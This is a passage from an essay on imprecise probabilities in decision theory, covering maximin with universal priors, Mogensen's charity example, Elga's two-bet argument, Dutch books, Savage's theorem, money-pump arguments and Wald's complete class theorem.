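Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives 2, but each time it is taken there is an even chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, the next by 1/4, and so on. If ending means death, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3. If ending only means that the prior makes no more predictions, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 forever, and always choosing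 the risky action is worth 4/3. A maximin agent then prefers the risky action, even though maximin is a pessimistic rule.

Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that interpreting missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. They point out that their integral is sometimes easier to approximate by computer than the usual expected utility, but an ideal agent doesn't need that advantage.

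### When the rules exclude nothing

Suppose an agent's set contains every universal prior, and the agent cares about only a fixed number of steps. For any policy, some universal prior makes that policy's actions the only optimal ones, so neither maximality nor E-admissibility rules out any policy. For maximality, it is enough that the set contains Leike and Hutter's indifference prior. That prior gives every policy the same expected reward, so no policy can be better than another under every prior in the set.

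Maximin doesn't help either, because the lowest expected reward is zero for every policy. By the lemma about mixtures, some universal prior gives 99.9% of its weight to an environment where every reward is zero, and others give such an environment even more. To get guidance from any of these rules, an agent needs a smaller set of priors, which again requires a principle for excluding machines.

A reasoner with a smaller set can have clear guidance about everyday goals. For example, no distribution most of us would take seriously implies that crossing a motorway blindfolded is safer than using the footbridge. But Mogensen argues that maximality may provide very little guidance to someone who wants to do the most good for everyone, now and in the future.

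He compares two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to children with critical illnesses, at an average cost of about $7,500. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that it achieves something as good as saving a young child's life for every $757 to $3,197. The nets have much better direct effects, but they also have indirect effects. Saving children's lives might increase the population, or reduce it if parents who expect their children to survive have fewer of them. A larger population might produce more inventions or do more damage to the environment, and any of these changes could slightly affect the risk of human extinction.

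Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. At that rate, a change of 10^(−16) in the risk is worth as much as one life, so a donation that saves one life but increases the risk by more than this does more harm than good.

Mogensen thinks a rational agent's set will contain some distributions that favour the nets and others that favour the wishes, so maximality permits donating to either. He admits that he can't prove this and relies largely on intuition.

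*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects that maximality gives outliers too much influence. A single distribution at the edge of the set can block a preference that all the others support, and whether it belongs in the set may depend on how we draw a vague boundary. This problem is serious when only a few distributions disagree, but less so in Mogensen's example, where many might disagree because a tiny change in risk is enough to reverse the ranking.

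### Other reasons, and plans

When maximality leaves several options open, the agent may have other reasons to choose between them. In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) suggest that it could use another rule, such as maximin, or choose the plan that best respects moral duties that don't depend on consequences. A donor might choose the bed nets because they feel a duty to help children in danger now, without claiming that this will have the best consequences overall. Choosing by duty is reasonable, but it doesn't help someone who cares only about consequences.

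A commenter on *Winning isn't enough* suggests that an agent might be able to rank whole plans even if it can't rank the individual acts. For example, suppose its credence in H ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, and it will receive a free report that has a 60% chance of being right, whether H is true or false. After a report in favour of H, its credence will range from about 0.39 to 0.78, so it still won't be able to rank a bet of 10 on H against doing nothing. If the report goes against H, it won't be able to rank a bet against H against doing nothing either.

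But a plan to bet whichever way the report points has a 60% chance of winning under every distribution, so it is worth 2. Before the report arrives, maximality therefore excludes the plan of never betting. In practice, seeking information has side effects, and the reply in the comments points out that these may make it impossible to compare doing research with not doing it. Still, the example shows that applying maximality to plans can give different results from applying it to one act at a time.

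### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses this difference to argue that perfectly rational agents always have precise credences. Someone offers you two bets in quick succession:

- Bet A: you lose 10 if H is true and win 15 otherwise.
- Bet B: you win 15 if H is true and lose 10 otherwise.

You know in advance that you will get both offers, and that you will learn nothing about H between them. You care only about money, and each unit is worth the same to you. If your credence in H ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, your four possible plans have these values:

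| Plan | If H is true | If H is false | Expected value at 0.3 | Expected value at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Accept only A | −10 | 15 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| Accept only B | 15 | −10 | −2.5 | 7.5 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone with a precise credence accepts Bet A if that credence is below 0.6 and Bet B if it is above 0.4, so they always accept at least one. But someone with a set of priors who applies maximality to each bet separately may refuse both, giving up the certain gain of 5 from taking both. Elga thinks no perfectly rational agent would do that.

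Levi accepted that a rational agent may refuse both bets. Teddy Seidenfeld took a similar view. On hearing that General Marshall defined a coward as someone who wouldn't take either side of a bet at certain odds, he replied that "cowards may be rational". Elga admits that he has no further argument against this view. He can only ask readers to imagine the case vividly and agree that the agent has made a mistake.

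Other defenders of imprecision might adopt a stricter rule, such as betting according to the midpoint of the interval. You would then accept both bets. But if a ticket pays 100 when H is true, you would also have to value it at exactly 50. Elga asks why evidence too unclear to support an exact credence should support an exact price.

Maximin leads you to take both bets in another way. Mogensen points out that you can reason backwards from the last choice. If you have accepted Bet A, you will accept Bet B because the two together guarantee a gain of 5. If you have refused Bet A, you will refuse Bet B because its lowest expected value is −2.5. You therefore gain 5 by accepting Bet A and nothing by refusing it, so you take both bets. Maximin doesn't give the ticket a single price, since you would buy it for at most 30 and sell it for at least 70. These prices are as exact as the ends of your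 interval, so Elga's complaint about exactness applies again unless the ends are vague.

*Narrowing the credence.* One proposal is that refusing Bet A should remove the distributions that favoured accepting it. Your credence in H would then range from 0.6 to 0.7, and you would accept Bet B. Elga raises what seems a decisive objection, that you would be changing your opinion without new evidence. On this proposal, someone undecided about the weather would become confident that it will rain if they put on a rain poncho, and confident that it won't if they put on a suede jacket.

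You could instead keep your credence and plan to accept Bet B if you refuse Bet A. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money and has a very imprecise credence about rain. In one case, she refuses Bet A and then considers Bet B. In another, she is offered only Bet B. Accepting Bet B has the same possible results in both cases, so Elga concludes that if she may refuse it in one, she may refuse it in the other. He compares a rule against breaking plans to a rule against breaking mirrors, which gives you a reason to comply only if you mind breaking mirrors.

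One could judge the sequence as a whole and say that each refusal is rational but refusing both bets is not. Elga gives the same reply, because Sally would still have to accept Bet B if she had refused Bet A, but not otherwise.

Elga is right that Sally's earlier refusal doesn't change the value of Bet B. But her beliefs don't favour either accepting or refusing it, so she needs another way to choose, and she can use the fact that she refused Bet A. If she accepts Bet B for that reason, she avoids refusing both bets without choosing anything she considers worse. Sally can therefore always avoid refusing both, but this doesn't prove that rationality requires her to. A defender of imprecision still has to say either that past choices can affect what is rational now, or that a rational agent may knowingly refuse both bets and so turn down a certain gain of 5.

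### Dutch books

Elga's argument is a variant of a Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept and that together guarantee a loss. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) gives the example of someone whose credence is 0.5 that it will rain today and 0.6 that it won't. They pay $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and $0.60 for one worth $1 if it doesn't, so they spend $1.10 and get back $1 whether or not it rains.

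The basic argument has three premises:

1. An agent has a number for each proposition, and considers this a fair price for a ticket worth 1 if the proposition is true.
2. It will buy or sell any combination of tickets at its fair prices.
3. Being willing to accept a sure loss is irrational.

It follows that the numbers must satisfy the laws of probability. But premise 1 already assumes precision, because it gives every proposition a single price at which the agent would either buy or sell. An agent whose credence in H ranges from 0.45 to 0.65 might instead buy a ticket on H for at most 0.45 and sell one for at least 0.65. If it accepts only bets whose expected gain is at least zero under every distribution in its set, no combination of those bets can guarantee a loss.

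An agent that applies maximality to each bet separately has less protection against sure loss. It may buy a ticket on H for 0.60, since its credence in H might be as high as 0.65, and a ticket against H for 0.50, since its credence in "not H" might be as high as 0.55. It would then pay 1.10 for a certain return of 1, just like the person with inconsistent credences. Maximality rules out buying the two tickets as a package, so the agent can avoid this loss as Sally does, by considering the bets together.

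Another kind of Dutch book argument uses bets made at different times and concerns how credences should change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* distinguishes it from the basic argument. An agent that doesn't update by Bayes' rule may accept a series of bets that guarantees a loss. This supports updating by Bayes' rule but doesn't favor any particular prior.

*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (Rescorla 2016) describes a dispute about how much Dutch book arguments prove when the bets are spread over time. Van Fraassen used one to defend the principle of Reflection, which requires your credences now to agree with the credences you expect to have later. Suppose you know that after several drinks tonight you will be confident that you can drive safely. Reflection would require you to be equally confident now. Because of cases like this, some philosophers conclude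 that something must be wrong with such arguments.

Even the basic argument is directly about prices, so to get a conclusion about belief we need to add that an agent's credences determine the prices it should consider fair. And if we grant everything in the argument, it still gives no reason to prefer Ann's credence of 1/2 to Ben's 1/25, because nobody can make a Dutch book against either of them.

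### Savage's theorem

Savage started from preferences between acts instead of prices. His first axiom requires an agent's preferences to be transitive and complete. Another requires that when two acts have the same result in some states of the world, the agent compare them only by their results in the other states. With a few more axioms, Savage proved that the agent ranks acts by expected utility under some probability distribution. His theorem doesn't apply to an agent that can't rank betting on H against doing nothing, because that agent's preferences are incomplete.

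Even when an agent satisfies the axioms, the theorem describes its preferences, not the beliefs behind them. Suppose we double the probability of every world where it rains, relative to the others, and halve the value of everything that happens in those worlds. Every product of probability and value changes by the same factor, so the ranking of acts stays the same. The agent's choices alone therefore don't show whether it thinks rain is likely or cares more about what happens when it rains. Savage gets a unique distribution by assuming that a result has the same value in every world.

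The theorem is also compatible with any prior. Ann and Ben could both satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still have different priors, which we could work out from their choices.

### Money pumps for completeness

Anyone who uses a representation theorem against imprecise agents needs an argument for completeness itself. Gustafsson (2022) tries to provide one in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity together entail expected utility theory, and he claims to have compelling arguments for the first three and something close to one for continuity.

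A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off than before. Suppose an agent with incomplete preferences has 0.5 for certain, and someone offers to exchange it for the bet on H, whose expected value ranges from −1 to 3. The agent can't rank the two, so it may accept. The person then offers 0 for the bet. The agent can't rank these either, so it may accept again and end up with 0 when it could have kept 0.5.

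The argument doesn't assume completeness, but it does assume that the agent is free to make any trade it doesn't consider worse, and that what the agent may do now depends only on what can still happen, not on what it has given up. It also assumes that preferences are irrational if they permit an agent to end up with less than it could have kept.

Money pumps are, in one respect, a stronger argument against cyclic preferences than against incomplete ones. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will want to make every trade. An agent with incomplete preferences doesn't prefer to make either trade in the example, so it can refuse either one without acting against its preferences.

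*Money-Pump Arguments* lists common objections, including that an agent could avoid the pump by looking ahead or by sticking to a plan. Looking ahead isn't enough in this example, because the agent can foresee only that it will be allowed to accept the second trade. But if it also remembers that it gave up 0.5, it can refuse to exchange the bet for 0. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* criticises Gustafsson's argument against cyclic preferences for ignoring memory and foresight, and memory matters even more in this example.

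Gustafsson rejects "resolute choice", the view that an agent should keep to its plan even when it would now prefer something else. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) also argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, because rationality applies to each action and not to the whole series. But the paper questions whether being exploitable proves that an agent is irrational. If we judge each action separately, both trades were permissible, and it is unclear where the agent went wrong.

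An imprecise agent doesn't have to be resolute in the way Gustafsson rejects. It can pick any distribution in its set and choose the plan that is best under it. If it updates every distribution by Bayes' rule, the rest of the plan will remain best under the one it picked. No alternative will ever be better under every distribution, so the agent can follow the plan without choosing anything it considers worse. It also can't end up with a sure loss, since any plan certain to do better would have had a higher expected utility under the distribution it picked.

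This is a good reply to the claim that incomplete preferences make exploitation unavoidable. It won't satisfy someone who thinks a rational agent's preferences must rule out the money pump without help from its memory. But even if rationality does require complete preferences, the other axioms are still needed to get a single probability distribution. Maximin, for example, gives complete preferences to an agent with imprecise beliefs.

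### The complete class theorem

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem starts from dominance between plans instead of preferences. One plan dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Suppose that there are finitely many states, that every outcome has a numerical utility, and that the agent may choose between plans at random. Then, by the theorem, every undominated plan maximises expected utility under some prior over the states.

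In Elga's example, accepting both bets dominates refusing both. The other three plans are undominated, and each is best for some range of priors:

- Accepting only A is best if the probability of H is at most 0.4.
- Accepting both is best if it is between 0.4 and 0.6.
- Accepting only B is best if it is at least 0.6.

The theorem neither assumes nor proves that an agent's beliefs are complete. Suppose you have an imprecise credence of 0.3 to 0.7 and accept both bets because you dislike risk. Your behaviour would then fit a precise credence of 0.45, 0.5 or 0.55, although you never had a precise credence.

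A rule against dominated plans forbids refusing both bets only because you are certain that they will pay as described. An agent that considers every computable environment possible doesn't have this certainty. Leike and Hutter's result about Pareto optimality shows that no policy is dominated across the whole class of such environments, so the rule excludes nothing for this agent.

### Behaving as if one had a prior

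Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that Dutch books, complete class theorems and arguments for the axioms of representation theorems show, at most, that an agent will be open to playing a dominated strategy unless it behaves as if it had some prior and some utility function. They don't require the agent to choose by writing down that prior and maximising expected utility, and they don't determine which prior its behaviour should fit.

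An agent can therefore use imprecise credences and still avoid sure losses. Clifton and DiGiovanni give the example of Dynamic Strong Maximality, a rule that determines which whole plans the agent's set of priors permits. The agent picks one of these plans, perhaps using one of its other principles, and follows it. As the comments make clear, repeating this procedure at every step wouldn't be safe alone, because the agent could pick a different plan each time. It would also have to exclude options that were dominated from its earlier point of view.

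Clifton and DiGiovanni say that avoiding dominated strategies is not by itself a reason to use this procedure or to pick a precise prior. They acknowledge that someone might prefer precise Bayesianism because it is a simpler way to avoid dominated strategies. But the reason would then be simplicity, which we would have to weigh against the principles that support imprecise credences.

One commenter suggests that the prior that fits an agent's behaviour must at least belong to the agent's set of priors. The agent may have to bet on almost any question, so to avoid dominated strategies it must commit in advance to particular odds, and it may only use odds that its set allows. The reply in the comments is that this prior is just a mathematical device for describing behaviour and might not be reasonable to believe. Even if the commenter is right, the agent could have picked a plan that fitted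 a different prior in the set.
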